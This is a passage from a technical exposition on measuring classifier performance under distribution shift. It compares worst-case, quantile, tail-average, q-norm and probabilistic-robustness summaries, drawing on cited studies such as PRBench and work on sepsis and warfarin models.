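The gap between worst-copy and worst-version performance can be as large as the worst-copy score. With ten cases and five copies, a classifier could get cases 1 and 2 wrong on the first copy, cases 3 and 4 wrong on the second, and so on. It would score 80% on every copy, so its average and worst-copy performance would both be 80%. But its worst-version performance would be 0%, because it would get each case wrong on one copy. If it got the same two cases wrong on every copy, all three figures would be 80%.

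Worst-version performance also tends to fall as the tester adds versions, even if none of them is especially hard. With 20 versions of each case, a classifier that errs at random on 5% of versions would get every version right in only about 36% of cases. So a reader can't tell from a figure like the 38% that Thakur and colleagues reported for GPT-OSS-20B whether a model fails often on a few kinds of rewording or occasionally on all of them.

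Worst-copy performance is useful when a change affects all cases alike, as when a hospital installs a new scanner. Worst-version performance is useful when changes can differ from case to case, as when a fraudster words each message separately, or when a user needs the right answer however a question is phrased.

### Worst frames in videos

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) measured worst-version performance on real videos. They took one frame from each of 3,139 videos and up to ten frames on either side of it, all within about 0.3 seconds. A classifier got credit for a video only if it was right on every frame. Across more than 45 classifiers, the median drop in accuracy was 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. The best classifier on the first dataset fell from 84.8% to 70.2%.

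Labelling errors matter a lot under this measure, since one mislabelled frame in twenty can make a case count as a failure. Four expert annotators therefore compared each neighbouring frame with the original and discarded the neighbour if the scene had visibly changed or the label no longer fitted. Without this review, the best classifier's loss would have been 16.2 points instead of 14.6.

Shankar and colleagues searched for the worst frame separately for each classifier, so two classifiers could fail on different frames of the same video. They also tried a fixed set, made up of the neighbouring frame from each video that the most classifiers got wrong. Accuracy again fell substantially, but by less, because a classifier can't do better on its own worst frames than on frames chosen any other way.

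Running a separate search for each classifier estimates how often that classifier will fail on at least one frame of a short clip. A fixed set of frames lets a tester compare classifiers on the same images, but which frames it contains depends on the classifiers used to select them. A new classifier with unusual weaknesses may look better than it should, because nobody chose frames to expose those weaknesses.

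A parallel study by Gu and colleagues found a loss of only about 3 points for the best classifiers. Shankar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of measure. Gu and colleagues counted errors on frames exactly a given distance away, while the worst-version measure counts a video as failed if the classifier gets any frame within that distance wrong. As in the ten-case example, errors spread over many videos lower the worst-version score much more than the same number of errors in one video.

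### Worst subpopulations

Reweighted copies change only the weights of the cases, and an unrestricted worst case over them is useless. If a classifier makes even one error, the tester can put all the weight on that case and get an accuracy of 0%. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) avoids this by limiting the shift set to subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the original population, which is the same as capping the importance weights at $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=20\%$, no kind of case can become more than five times as common.

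The tester also chooses the attributes $Z$ that define subpopulations, such as age and region. Let $\mu(z)$ be the classifier's expected loss on cases with $Z=z$. The worst subpopulation then consists of the cases with the highest values of $\mu$, up to a share $\alpha$, and its expected loss is a tail average:

$$W_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_{1-t}\,dt,$$

where $q_u$ is the $u$-quantile of $\mu(Z)$, the value that a share $u$ of the population lies below. If no large group of cases sits exactly at the cut-off, this is the mean of $\mu(Z)$ among cases with $\mu(Z)\ge q_{1-\alpha}$. Finance uses the same quantity, under the name conditional value at risk (CVaR), to measure heavy losses on a portfolio.

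Suppose a population has four groups:

| Group | Share of population | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 20% |
| 4 | 5% | 40% |

The overall error rate is 10%. The worst 5% of the population is group 4, with an error rate of 40%. The worst 10% is group 4 and a third of group 3, which gives 30%. The worst 20% is groups 3 and 4 together, which gives 25%.

A tester who doesn't want to choose a subpopulation size in advance can set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which $W_\alpha$ stays within it. If error rates up to 25% are acceptable, the smallest $\alpha$ here is 20%. Every subpopulation at least that large then has an acceptable error rate, including those nobody thought to define. A smaller $\alpha$ is better, because only subpopulations smaller than $\alpha$ can exceed the limit.

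The choice of $Z$ matters as much as the choice of $\alpha$. If $Z$ includes the whole input and the true class, the tester can pick out individual errors. Under 0–1 loss, the worst subpopulation then contains as many misclassified cases as will fit, so its error rate is the overall error rate divided by $\alpha$, capped at 100%. Every classifier with 90% accuracy would have a 50% error rate on its worst 20%, so the measure would add nothing to ordinary accuracy. The measure becomes informative when $Z$ describes groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

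Li, Namkoong and Xia applied the method to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. The models predict a number, so the loss is squared error. Patients aged 50 or over from the least represented racial group made up 5% of the data, which is one way to justify $\alpha=5\%$. At that size, the worst-case loss was up to six times the average loss. A simple linear model did about as well as three alternatives at every subgroup size.

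In their other application, the model that did best on average was not the one that did best in the worst case. Four neural networks classified land use in satellite images from before 2014 with similar accuracy, between 59% and 61%. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT had a much lower loss on the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was the most accurate, at 56% against 51% to 53% for the others. On images from Africa, its accuracy was 38%, and the others reached at most 33%. Choosing by the worst case would therefore have given the right model, though four models are only modest evidence. CLIP had also learned from 400 million captioned images, so users already had reason to expect it to cope better with change.

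### Fixing some variables

The worst subpopulation may differ from the original population in ways that the tester didn't intend. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the tester more control by dividing the variables into three sets. The fixed variables $F$ keep their distribution, the changeable variables $C$ may change in how they depend on $F$, and the remaining variables $R$ keep their relation to both. The original distribution is

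$$P(F)\,P(C\mid F)\,P(R\mid C,F),$$

and only the middle factor changes. To find the worst case, the tester takes the worst share $\alpha$ separately within each value of $F$ and then averages over $F$ in its original proportions. If nothing is fixed, this reduces to the tail average above.

Suppose half the patients are old, and doctors order a blood test for half of the patients in each age group. The classifier's error rates are 5% for young patients with a test, 15% for young patients without one, 20% for old patients with a test and 40% for old patients without one. The overall error rate is 20%. If nothing is held fixed, the worst half of the population is all the old patients, with an error rate of 30%. If the age mix is held fixed, the worst half is the untested patients of both ages, with an error rate of 27.5%. The second figure is the error rate at a hospital with the same patients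 that orders no tests, so it is the relevant one for someone worried about testing policy.

Subbaswamy and colleagues used this method on a classifier for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They fixed the patients' demographics and disease status and let the ordering of tests change. The smaller the worst subsample, the weaker its correlation between having sepsis and getting a test. They concluded that the classifier would do worse in hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively, which could go into a warning label. (Their estimates also agreed with the classifier's accuracy at a second hospital.)

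### The smallest harmful shift

In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) set a loss $r$ and find the smallest shift that causes it, rather than limiting the size of the shift and finding the highest loss. The larger this smallest shift is, the more stable the model. The two questions are closely linked, since a shift of size $\varepsilon$ can cause a loss of $r$ only if the smallest shift that does so is no larger than $\varepsilon$.

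Their measure of size covers both altering and reweighting. Moving a case from $x$ to $x'$ and giving it a weight $w$ costs

$$\theta_1\,w\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2+\theta_2\,(w\log w-w+1),$$

and the size of the shift is the average cost over all cases, with weights that average 1. The labels stay as they are. The tester sets the prices $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. An infinite $\theta_1$ rules out altered inputs, and an infinite $\theta_2$ rules out reweighting.

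With reweighting alone and 0–1 loss, the result again depends only on ordinary accuracy. The smallest perturbation that raises an error rate from 10% to 30% triples the weight of every misclassified case, and its size is about $0.154\,\theta_2$ for any classifier with a 10% error rate. When inputs can move, the size also depends on how far each correctly classified case is from the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, which differs between classifiers of equal accuracy.

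Blanchet and colleagues compared three ways of training a small neural network to predict whether Californians earn more than \$50,000 a year. Adversarial training, which prepares a model for altered inputs, gave the most stable network when altering inputs carried a low penalty. A method that gives more weight to cases with high losses did best when reweighting carried a low penalty. Both produced more stable networks than ordinary training. The ranking of these two methods therefore depends on the penalties, so a tester has to decide how much measurement error is as plausible as a given change in the population.

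They also let one feature vary at a time to find the ones the network was most sensitive to. One of these features records whether someone is American Indian. The network's accuracy was 82% overall but only 72% for the racial group on which it did worst.

### Limiting the shift with parameters

A minimum size doesn't guarantee that a subpopulation is plausible. Thams and colleagues show this with a simple version of their laboratory-testing example, in which half the patients are sick and doctors order the test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. With disease status fixed, the worst 20% can include only tested patients among the healthy, since 27% of them had the test, and only untested patients among the sick, since 27% of them did not. The worst case is therefore again the implausible hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick one.

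Larger subsamples help less than one might expect. In a subsample of half the patients in each group, up to 54% of the healthy patients and as few as 46% of the sick ones could have had the test. At a hospital with these rates, doctors would order the test more often for healthy patients than for sick ones.

Limits on the parameters, as in the earlier version of this example, can exclude such hospitals. Here Thams and colleagues add $\delta_0+\delta_1Y$ to the log-odds of a test, where $Y$ is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, so $\delta_0$ changes how much a hospital tests overall and $\delta_1$ changes how strongly testing depends on illness. If $\delta_1$ stays at 0 and $\delta_0$ can range from −2 to 2, testing of healthy patients can range from about 5% to 73% and testing of sick patients from 27% to 95%. At each value of $\delta_0$, sick patients are more likely than healthy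 ones to get the test. A tester who thinks hospitals also differ somewhat in how selectively they test can add a small range for $\delta_1$.

This kind of test also shows which direction of change does harm. In the simple example, a small increase in testing slightly improved the predictions and a large one made them worse. A decrease did more harm than an equal increase. A tester who finds log-odds hard to judge can choose the limit from the overall testing rate, because each value of $\delta_0$ gives a different rate when only $\delta_0$ changes. For example, the tester could ask what happens if testing falls from 20% to 15% of patients.

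### When a worst case is the right summary

Reporting a minimum is most justified when an opponent can choose the shift, when nobody knows how to weight the shifts, or when failure is intolerable. These conditions often hold only in part.

If a spammer can study a filter and rewrite messages until they get through, an average over random rewordings will be far too optimistic. The spammer alters each message separately, so the relevant measure is performance on the worst version of each one. But this argument assumes that the opponent can find the classifier's weaknesses and wants to cause the errors that the test counts. A spammer gains nothing when the filter blocks legitimate mail, so a worst case over all errors would exaggerate the threat. The argument also doesn't apply to changes caused by weather or ageing equipment, which aren't aimed at the classifier's weaknesses.

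Ignorance of the weighting is a weaker reason than it seems. The lowest average over all possible weightings puts all the weight on the worst shift:

$$\min_\pi\sum_s\pi(s)A(s)=\min_s A(s).$$

Reporting the minimum therefore protects against every weighting, including absurd ones that testers usually know enough to rule out. In the earlier example of five copies, A scored 86% to 90% on four copies and 60% on the fifth, while B scored 78% to 82% on all of them. Suppose the tester knows only that the fifth shift will occur at most a quarter of the time. A's average could then be as low as 79.5%, and B's as low as 78.75%. A is now the more cautious choice, although its lowest score on any single copy is worse than B's.

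If failure is intolerable, a classifier's minimum must stay above some floor. Only B qualifies with a floor of 75%, but both qualify with a floor of 50%, and the minimum then gives no further reason to prefer B. A failure is intolerable in this sense only if no finite loss describes it or nobody can estimate its probability. An expected loss can account for a failure that is a thousand times as bad as an ordinary error and has a known probability of 1%.

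Li, Namkoong and Xia give a moral reason for using worst cases, citing the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are unjust unless they benefit the worst-off. They treat the classifier's loss as something to distribute fairly. This argument is persuasive for groups of people who all use the same classifier, but weaker for a set of possible futures, only one of which will happen, and for a subpopulation whose members have nothing in common except a high expected loss.

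### Conservatism and hard cases

Limiting the parameters answers the complaint that worst cases are implausible. But Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes, the worst-case loss will be too optimistic and may give false confidence. A tester can reduce this risk by reporting the worst case for several limits, to show how quickly performance falls as the limits widen.

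Even a plausible set may be too conservative when many things can change at once. The worst case then usually combines several changes close to their limits, each in the most harmful direction, and that combination may be very unlikely. The usual remedy is to fix the variables that are unlikely to change. How well this works depends on how well the tester knows which variables will stay fixed, and it does not account for how likely the remaining changes are to occur together.

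Another objection is that the worst case may just be the hardest case. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, studied models that predict whether patients will die in hospital. In their main dataset, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 89 died, against 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. They measured log loss, which penalises a prediction more the less probability it gave to what happened. Predicting the group's death rate for every patient would give a log loss of about 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. The older group is therefore likely to have the higher loss under almost any model, because its outcomes are harder to predict.

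Pfohl and colleagues tried many training methods meant to help the worst-off group, on five prediction tasks. With few exceptions, none did better for every group than ordinary training on all the data. They suggest that improving further may require more data or less noisy data. A low worst-case score may therefore reflect a limit of the data that switching to another available model would not remove.

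Comparing the score with the best achievable one deals with this objection. Let $A^*(s)$ again be the best accuracy that any classifier could reach under shift $s$. Decision theorists call the shortfall $A^*(s)-A(s)$ regret, and a tester can report the largest regret over the shift set instead of the lowest accuracy. Suppose two classifiers have to work in fog and in clear weather:

| | Fog | Clear weather | Lowest accuracy | Largest regret |
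|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 65% | 95% | | |
| Classifier A | 62% | 94% | 62% | 3 points |
| Classifier B | 64% | 80% | 64% | 15 points |

B has the higher minimum only because it is slightly better in fog, where no classifier can do well. A is close to the best achievable accuracy in both conditions.

Since $A^*$ is unknown, a tester needs a substitute. Pfohl and colleagues used a rough substitute in one of their training methods. From each group's loss, they subtracted the loss from predicting the group's outcome rate for every member. This corrects for differences in death rates but not for other reasons a group may be hard to predict.

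Another substitute is the best score among the classifiers under comparison, but then adding a losing classifier can change how the others rank. Suppose A scores 60% on one copy and 90% on another, while B scores 70% and 83%. A's largest regret is 10 points and B's is 7, so B wins. If a third classifier scores 50% and 95%, it comes last with a largest regret of 20 points, but it raises the best score on the second copy from 90% to 95%. B's largest regret becomes 12 points while A's stays at 10, so A now beats B.

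Comparing the classifier with existing practice avoids both problems. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested qSOFA, a simple warning score that hospitals already use, on the subsamples where their sepsis classifier did worst. The classifier was significantly more accurate at every subsample size. This is a demanding test for the classifier, because the patients were selected only for its poor performance on them.

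### A sampled minimum and a guaranteed bound

If the shift set contains only the copies that the tester scored, the lowest score is the worst-case accuracy, apart from sampling error. The same is true if the set also contains every mixture of those copies, because accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the accuracies on its parts. If the set is larger, the lowest score is only an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy.

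Random sampling can miss the worst shifts. Thams and colleagues tested a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, where 31 parameters control how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick appear in different groups. A targeted search found a shift in these parameters that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, and none of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered it as much. A targeted search gets closer to the worst case than random sampling, but it can also miss the worst shift.

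A certified bound is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, with a proof that no shift in the set can push accuracy below it. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, obtain one by randomly changing each image before classifying it, for example by shifting its colours. Two images that differ only slightly in colour then produce nearly the same range of randomised images, so the classifier must have nearly the same chance of classifying each one correctly.

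Their shift set contains every shift that keeps the labels and moves the images by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Some images can move a long way if others move very little. Let $\psi(d)$ be an upper limit on how much the chance of a correct answer can differ between two images at distance $d$. If $\psi$ is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, the average of $\psi(d)$ over all images is at most $\psi$ of the average distance. Accuracy under any shift in the set is therefore at least

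$$A(s_0)-\psi(\varepsilon),$$

where $A(s_0)$ is the randomised classifier's accuracy without a shift. If the random changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\psi(\varepsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\!\big(\varepsilon/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$, where erf is the error function from statistics. For a randomised classifier with 80% accuracy, the guarantees are as follows.

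| Average change $\varepsilon$ | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| $0.1\sigma$ | 76% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 60% |
| $\sigma$ | 42% |

More randomness makes the guaranteed accuracy fall more slowly as the shift grows, but it usually also lowers the accuracy when there is no shift. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. The randomised classifier's guaranteed accuracy was often higher than an ordinary network's measured accuracy under random shifts of the same size. For small shifts, it was also fairly close to the measured accuracy of a network trained on randomly changed images.

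The guarantee applies to the randomised classifier, not to the original one, and only to the kind of change the randomness imitates. A bound for colour shifts doesn't cover a blurred photograph, which counts as infinitely far from the original. The true worst case lies between the certified bound and the lowest score found. If the two are far apart, the classifier may be fragile in a way the search missed, or the bound may be loose.

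## Quantiles, tail averages and curves

Several summaries lie between the average and the minimum. Suppose a tester scores a classifier on 20 perturbed copies, gives them equal weights, and gets these accuracies, in per cent:

95, 94, 93, 93, 92, 92, 91, 91, 90, 90, 89, 89, 88, 87, 86, 84, 80, 74, 66, 46

The average is 85.5% and the minimum is 46%.

### Low quantiles

A low quantile is the highest score that the classifier reaches under all but a chosen share $\beta$ of the shifts:

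$$Q_\beta=\max\{t:\ P_{s\sim\pi}(A(s)\ge t)\ge 1-\beta\}.$$

With $\beta=10\%$, at least 18 of the 20 copies must score $t$ or more. The eighteenth-best score is 74%, so the classifier is at least 74% accurate under nine shifts in ten. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the lowest score among the copies.

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to real datasets collected under different conditions. It trains models to have a low loss at a high quantile, which corresponds to good performance at a low quantile. In one test, the models had to tell apart 182 animal species in photographs from 48 camera traps. The table gives the loss per trap, so lower is better. Invariant risk minimisation is a method for learning patterns that hold in every training dataset.

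| Training method | Average | 75% quantile | 90% quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 1.53 | 1.86 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Quantile training, 90% | 0.98 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.48 |

Ordinary training beats invariant risk minimisation on both the average and the worst trap, but it does worse at the 75% and 90% quantiles. Reporting only the average and the worst case would hide this. But only about five of the 48 traps lie beyond the 90% quantile, and Eastwood and colleagues did not compare quantiles on benchmarks with four or six datasets.

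A quantile does not reflect how bad the scores beyond it are. In the earlier example of 100 hospitals, classifier A was 90% accurate everywhere, while B was 91.5% accurate at 99 hospitals and 20% accurate at the last. The 5% quantile is 90% for A and 91.5% for B, so it does not show B's failure at the last hospital.

### Tail averages

A tail average over shifts is the mean score over the worst share $\beta$ of them:

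$$T_\beta=\frac1\beta\int_0^\beta Q_t\,dt.$$

The tail average uses the same formula as the worst subpopulation, with shifts in place of groups of cases. The worst 10% of the 20 copies are the two that scored 46% and 66%, so their tail average is 56%. For the 100 hospitals, the average over the worst 5% is 90% for A and 77.2% for B, so this measure also reveals B's failure.

| Share $\beta$ | Quantile | Tail average |
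|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 46% |
| 10% | 74% | 56% |
| 20% | 84% | 66.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 78.9% |

A tester can also compute the tail average without finding the quantile first. With $L(s)=1-A(s)$ as the error rate, the mean error rate over the worst share $\beta$ is

$$\min_a\left\{a+\frac1\beta\,E_{s\sim\pi}\big[\max(L(s)-a,0)\big]\right\}.$$

For $\beta=10\%$, any $a$ between 26% and 34% minimizes the expression. At $a=30\%$, only the two worst copies have losses above $a$, by 4 and 24 points, and the result is $30+10\times28/20=44\%$, which matches the accuracy of 56%. The expression is convex in the losses and in $a$, so tail averages are much easier to use in training than quantiles.

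A tail average would have helped in a second experiment by Eastwood and colleagues, which tested models on 43,793 groups of molecules averaging 3.6 molecules each. Compared with ordinary training, quantile training reduced the highest loss in any group from 16.04 to 7.16 but reduced the 99% quantile only from 0.49 to 0.46. An average over the worst 1%, about 438 groups, would have shown whether the gain extended beyond a few extreme groups.

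### The q-norm

Quantiles and tail averages involve a cut-off. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, instead use all the losses but give more influence to the large ones. For whole copies, their formula becomes

$$\lVert L\rVert_q=\Big(\sum_s\pi(s)\,L(s)^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$ this is the average loss. As $q$ grows, the largest loss dominates the sum, and the result approaches the worst case. The values for the 20 copies are as follows.

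| $q$ | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | $\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q-norm of the error rate | 14.5% | 18.4% | 40.1% | 52.4% | 54% |

Rice and colleagues compute the norm separately for each test case, over random perturbations of its input, and then average over the cases. This requires a smooth loss. Under 0–1 loss, a case that the classifier gets wrong with probability $p$ has a norm of $p^{1/q}$, which is $p$ on another scale. The limit of the norm as $q$ goes to infinity is also unaffected by any perturbation that has probability zero. With a smooth loss, perturbations close to such a perturbation give almost as high a loss, so the limit is still the worst case.

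Three networks were tested on CIFAR-10 images whose colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, could each change by up to 0.03. One network was trained in the ordinary way, one on randomly perturbed images, and one with worst-case training, in which an attack searches for the most harmful permitted change to each training image.

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Loss under attack |
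|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Worst-case | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The network with worst-case training has the highest loss at $q=1$ and the lowest at $q=100$, so which network looks best depends on $q$.

Even at $q=1{,}000$, the ordinary network's norm is far below its loss under attack, whereas the invented list's norm is close to its worst case at $q=100$. The difference comes from how probable the worst perturbations are. A group of perturbations with loss $L$ and total probability $v$ makes the norm at least $L\,v^{1/q}$. The worst of the 20 copies has $v=0.05$, so at $q=100$ the norm is at least $0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.97$ times the worst loss. In an image with thousands of colour values, the most harmful changes may have so little probability that even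 $q=1{,}000$ isn't enough. When Rice and colleagues perturbed images only by flipping, rotating, scaling and cropping them, which takes just a few parameters, the ordinary network's norm at $q=1{,}000$ was 4.889, close to the highest loss found, 5.625.

A given $q$ doesn't correspond to a fixed degree of caution. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that $q$ is hard to choose because it has no clear relationship to a model's robustness. A classifier's score of 74% under nine shifts in ten is much easier to understand than a 10-norm of 40.1%.

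### Tolerating a few bad perturbations

Robey and colleagues propose probabilistic robustness, which asks that a prediction be correct under all but a small share $\rho$ of perturbations. For test case $i$, let

$$p_i=P_{\delta\sim r}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

be the probability of a correct answer when the perturbation $\delta$ comes at random from a distribution $r$. The score is the share of cases that meet the standard:

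$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\frac1n\sum_i \mathbf 1[p_i\ge 1-\rho].$$

With a finite list of versions and $\rho=0$, this is worst-version performance. Averaging the $p_i$ instead gives average-case performance.

Changing $\rho$ from 10% to 1% can reverse the ranking of two training methods. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues found that 86.4% of images met the standard at $\rho=10\%$ with ordinary training and 83.2% with worst-case training. At $\rho=1\%$, the figures were 79.2% and 82.3%. Their method, which trains on a tail average over random perturbations of each image, reached 91.5% at $\rho=10\%$ and 88.6% at $\rho=1\%$. But its accuracy under attack was only 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for worst-case training.

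Random and worst-case perturbations differ so much because images have many dimensions. The worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ moves an image by the full $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong class. A random perturbation of the same length is spread over $d$ dimensions, so it typically moves the image by only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$ in that direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, where $d=3{,}072$, this is about 55 times smaller. Robey and colleagues prove a related result for a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes. The extra error from requiring robustness shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed $\rho$ above zero, but doesn't vanish at $\rho=0$.

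Probabilistic robustness applies to each case separately, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any whole perturbed copy of the test set. If every case fails under exactly 1% of perturbations, ProbAcc at $\rho=1\%$ is 100%. Accuracy on a typical large copy is then about 99% if the harmful perturbations differ from case to case. But if the same perturbations harm every case, as a scanner fault might, accuracy is 0% on one copy in a hundred.

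Because a whole copy has a score rather than being right or wrong like a single answer, the tester has to choose an acceptable score and report the share of shifts that reach it. If the acceptable score is 80%, 17 of the 20 copies in the list reach it, so the share is 85%. The tester can instead fix the share and report the score, which gives the quantile $Q_\beta$.

### PRBench

The benchmark *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods using 229 models on seven image datasets. In its tests, worst-case training usually improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Training for probabilistic robustness preserved more of that accuracy but left little or no robustness to strong attacks.

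The table shows five of the methods on CIFAR-10, all with the same type of network. "Stays correct" is the average probability that a correctly classified image is still classified correctly after random noise of up to the stated size is added. The last column uses $\rho=1\%$ and noise of up to 0.03. The hybrid method searches for harmful images whose neighbours also fool the network and trains on them.

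| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Stays correct, noise 0.03 | Stays correct, noise 0.12 | ProbAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 89.8% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 94.9% |
| Tail average | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 92.6% |
| Worst-case | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 98.0% |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 98.2% |

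Zhang and colleagues say that worst-case training provides probabilistic robustness "for free" and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The hybrid method has the best balance in this table, but it takes 160 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for worst-case training and 3 for ordinary training.

The advantage of worst-case training at low noise depends on leaving out the images that the network misclassified before any noise was added, as the last three columns do. Worst-case training produces more of these images. Multiplying the values in these columns by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of all images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the noise. At noise of 0.03, this share is 92.6% for ordinary training and 83.5% for worst-case training, so ordinary training does better by this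 measure.

Zhang and colleagues left these images out, arguing that an answer that stays wrong isn't meaningfully robust. But Robey and colleagues' formula compares each answer with the true class, so it already counts a consistently wrong answer as a failure. Leaving such images out is reasonable for measuring how much noise changes a network's correct answers. The share of all images is more useful for choosing a classifier.

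*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the PRBench measure to images of colorectal tissue, using changes more realistic than random noise in every pixel. The network ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of unaltered images correctly. Its average probability of staying correct was 77.0% under changes in colour saturation, 66.0% under defocus and only 40.2% under motion blur. A larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on unaltered images but barely better under motion blur, at 40.7%.

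### Performance against severity

The PRBench results cover four noise levels, so they also show how quickly each network gets worse as noise increases. This table gives the share of all images classified correctly both before and after noise is added.

| Training | No noise | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
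| Worst-case | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |

The averages of the second and third rows are close, at 83.4% and 82.0%, but the network trained on random noise is about ten points more accurate at 0.03 and 13 points less accurate at 0.12. A single number also can't show where each network stops being accurate enough for a user. If the user needs 80% accuracy, ordinary training fails somewhere between 0.03 and 0.08, training on random noise between 0.08 and 0.10, and worst-case training between 0.10 and 0.12.

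Researchers on adversarial attacks plot a similar curve for the worst case. If $d_i$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier get case $i$ wrong, the curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbf 1[d_i>\varepsilon],$$

the share of cases that withstand every perturbation up to size $\varepsilon$. (This $\rho$ is a function and has nothing to do with the tolerance above.) Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such curves to replace measurements at a single size. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows why that matters. Three measurements at different sizes ranked five CIFAR-10 classifiers differently because the curves cross several times. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls the curve the main tool that should drive robustness evaluations, but notes that attacks only estimate it. An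 attack may miss the smallest harmful perturbation and so overestimate $d_i$, which makes the curve too high.

The worst-case performance curve cannot rise as the perturbation limit increases, because a larger limit includes all the smaller perturbations. If the curve instead shows average performance at each severity, it can rise, as performance sometimes did when Cheng and colleagues removed an irrelevant column.

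A few preset severity levels may miss the most informative part of a curve. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured severity by the share of visual information that a corruption removes, from 0 to 1. They divided this range into 40 equal parts and counted a part as covered if it contained at least 20 images. For nine ImageNet-C corruptions, the benchmark's five levels covered between 33% and 59% of the range. With Gaussian noise, almost all images had lost at least half their information. A network called SIN did better than a related one on those images but worse over the full range.

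Shen and colleagues also collected answers from 7,718 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. Human accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and then much faster. Under uniform noise, DeiT-B was more accurate than DeiT-S, a smaller related network, until about 80% of the information was gone, then dropped well below it. The smoothing method used to fit the curves forces each one to fall or stay level, so it would hide any improvement under mild corruption.

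### Choosing the weighting and the scale

Quantiles, tail averages and q-norms all depend on how the copies are weighted. With equal weights on all 20 copies, the 10% quantile is 74% and the tail average over the worst 10% is 56%. If the copy that scored 46% carries 1% of the weight and the other 19 share the rest equally, the quantile stays at 74% but the tail average rises to 67%. If that copy carries 15%, both fall to 46%.

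In probabilistic robustness, the distribution of perturbations serves as the weighting. At a noise level of 0.12, the ordinary network in PRBench had an average probability of staying correct of 47.1% under uniform noise but 30.6% under Gaussian noise. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) criticises fixing this distribution in advance and proposes learning an unfavourable one instead, which gives a more cautious figure. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the tester still has to decide which distributions to allow.

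A curve needs a severity scale. Image editor settings may make a poor one because, as Shen and colleagues point out, the same increase in brightness can make objects harder to see in a bright photograph and easier to see in a dark one. Their own scale avoids this problem but works only for changes to pixels, not for geometric changes such as rotation.

Stretching a scale doesn't change which classifier does better on a given copy, but it can change the area under the curve, because that area is an average that weights every severity on the scale equally. Shen and colleagues report it as their main score and note that a tester could choose other weights, for example to emphasise heavy snow for a system used in the Arctic.

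## Sampling error and the search for the worst shift

A score on a perturbed copy of the test set is an estimate of the classifier's accuracy under that shift. If the true accuracy is $A$, a score from $n$ independent cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. For an accuracy of 85% and 1,000 cases, this is 1.13 percentage points. Sampling errors raise an average over copies about as often as they lower it, but they tend to lower the minimum. The minimum can also be too high, because the tester may not have tried the worst shift.

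### Why the lowest score is too low

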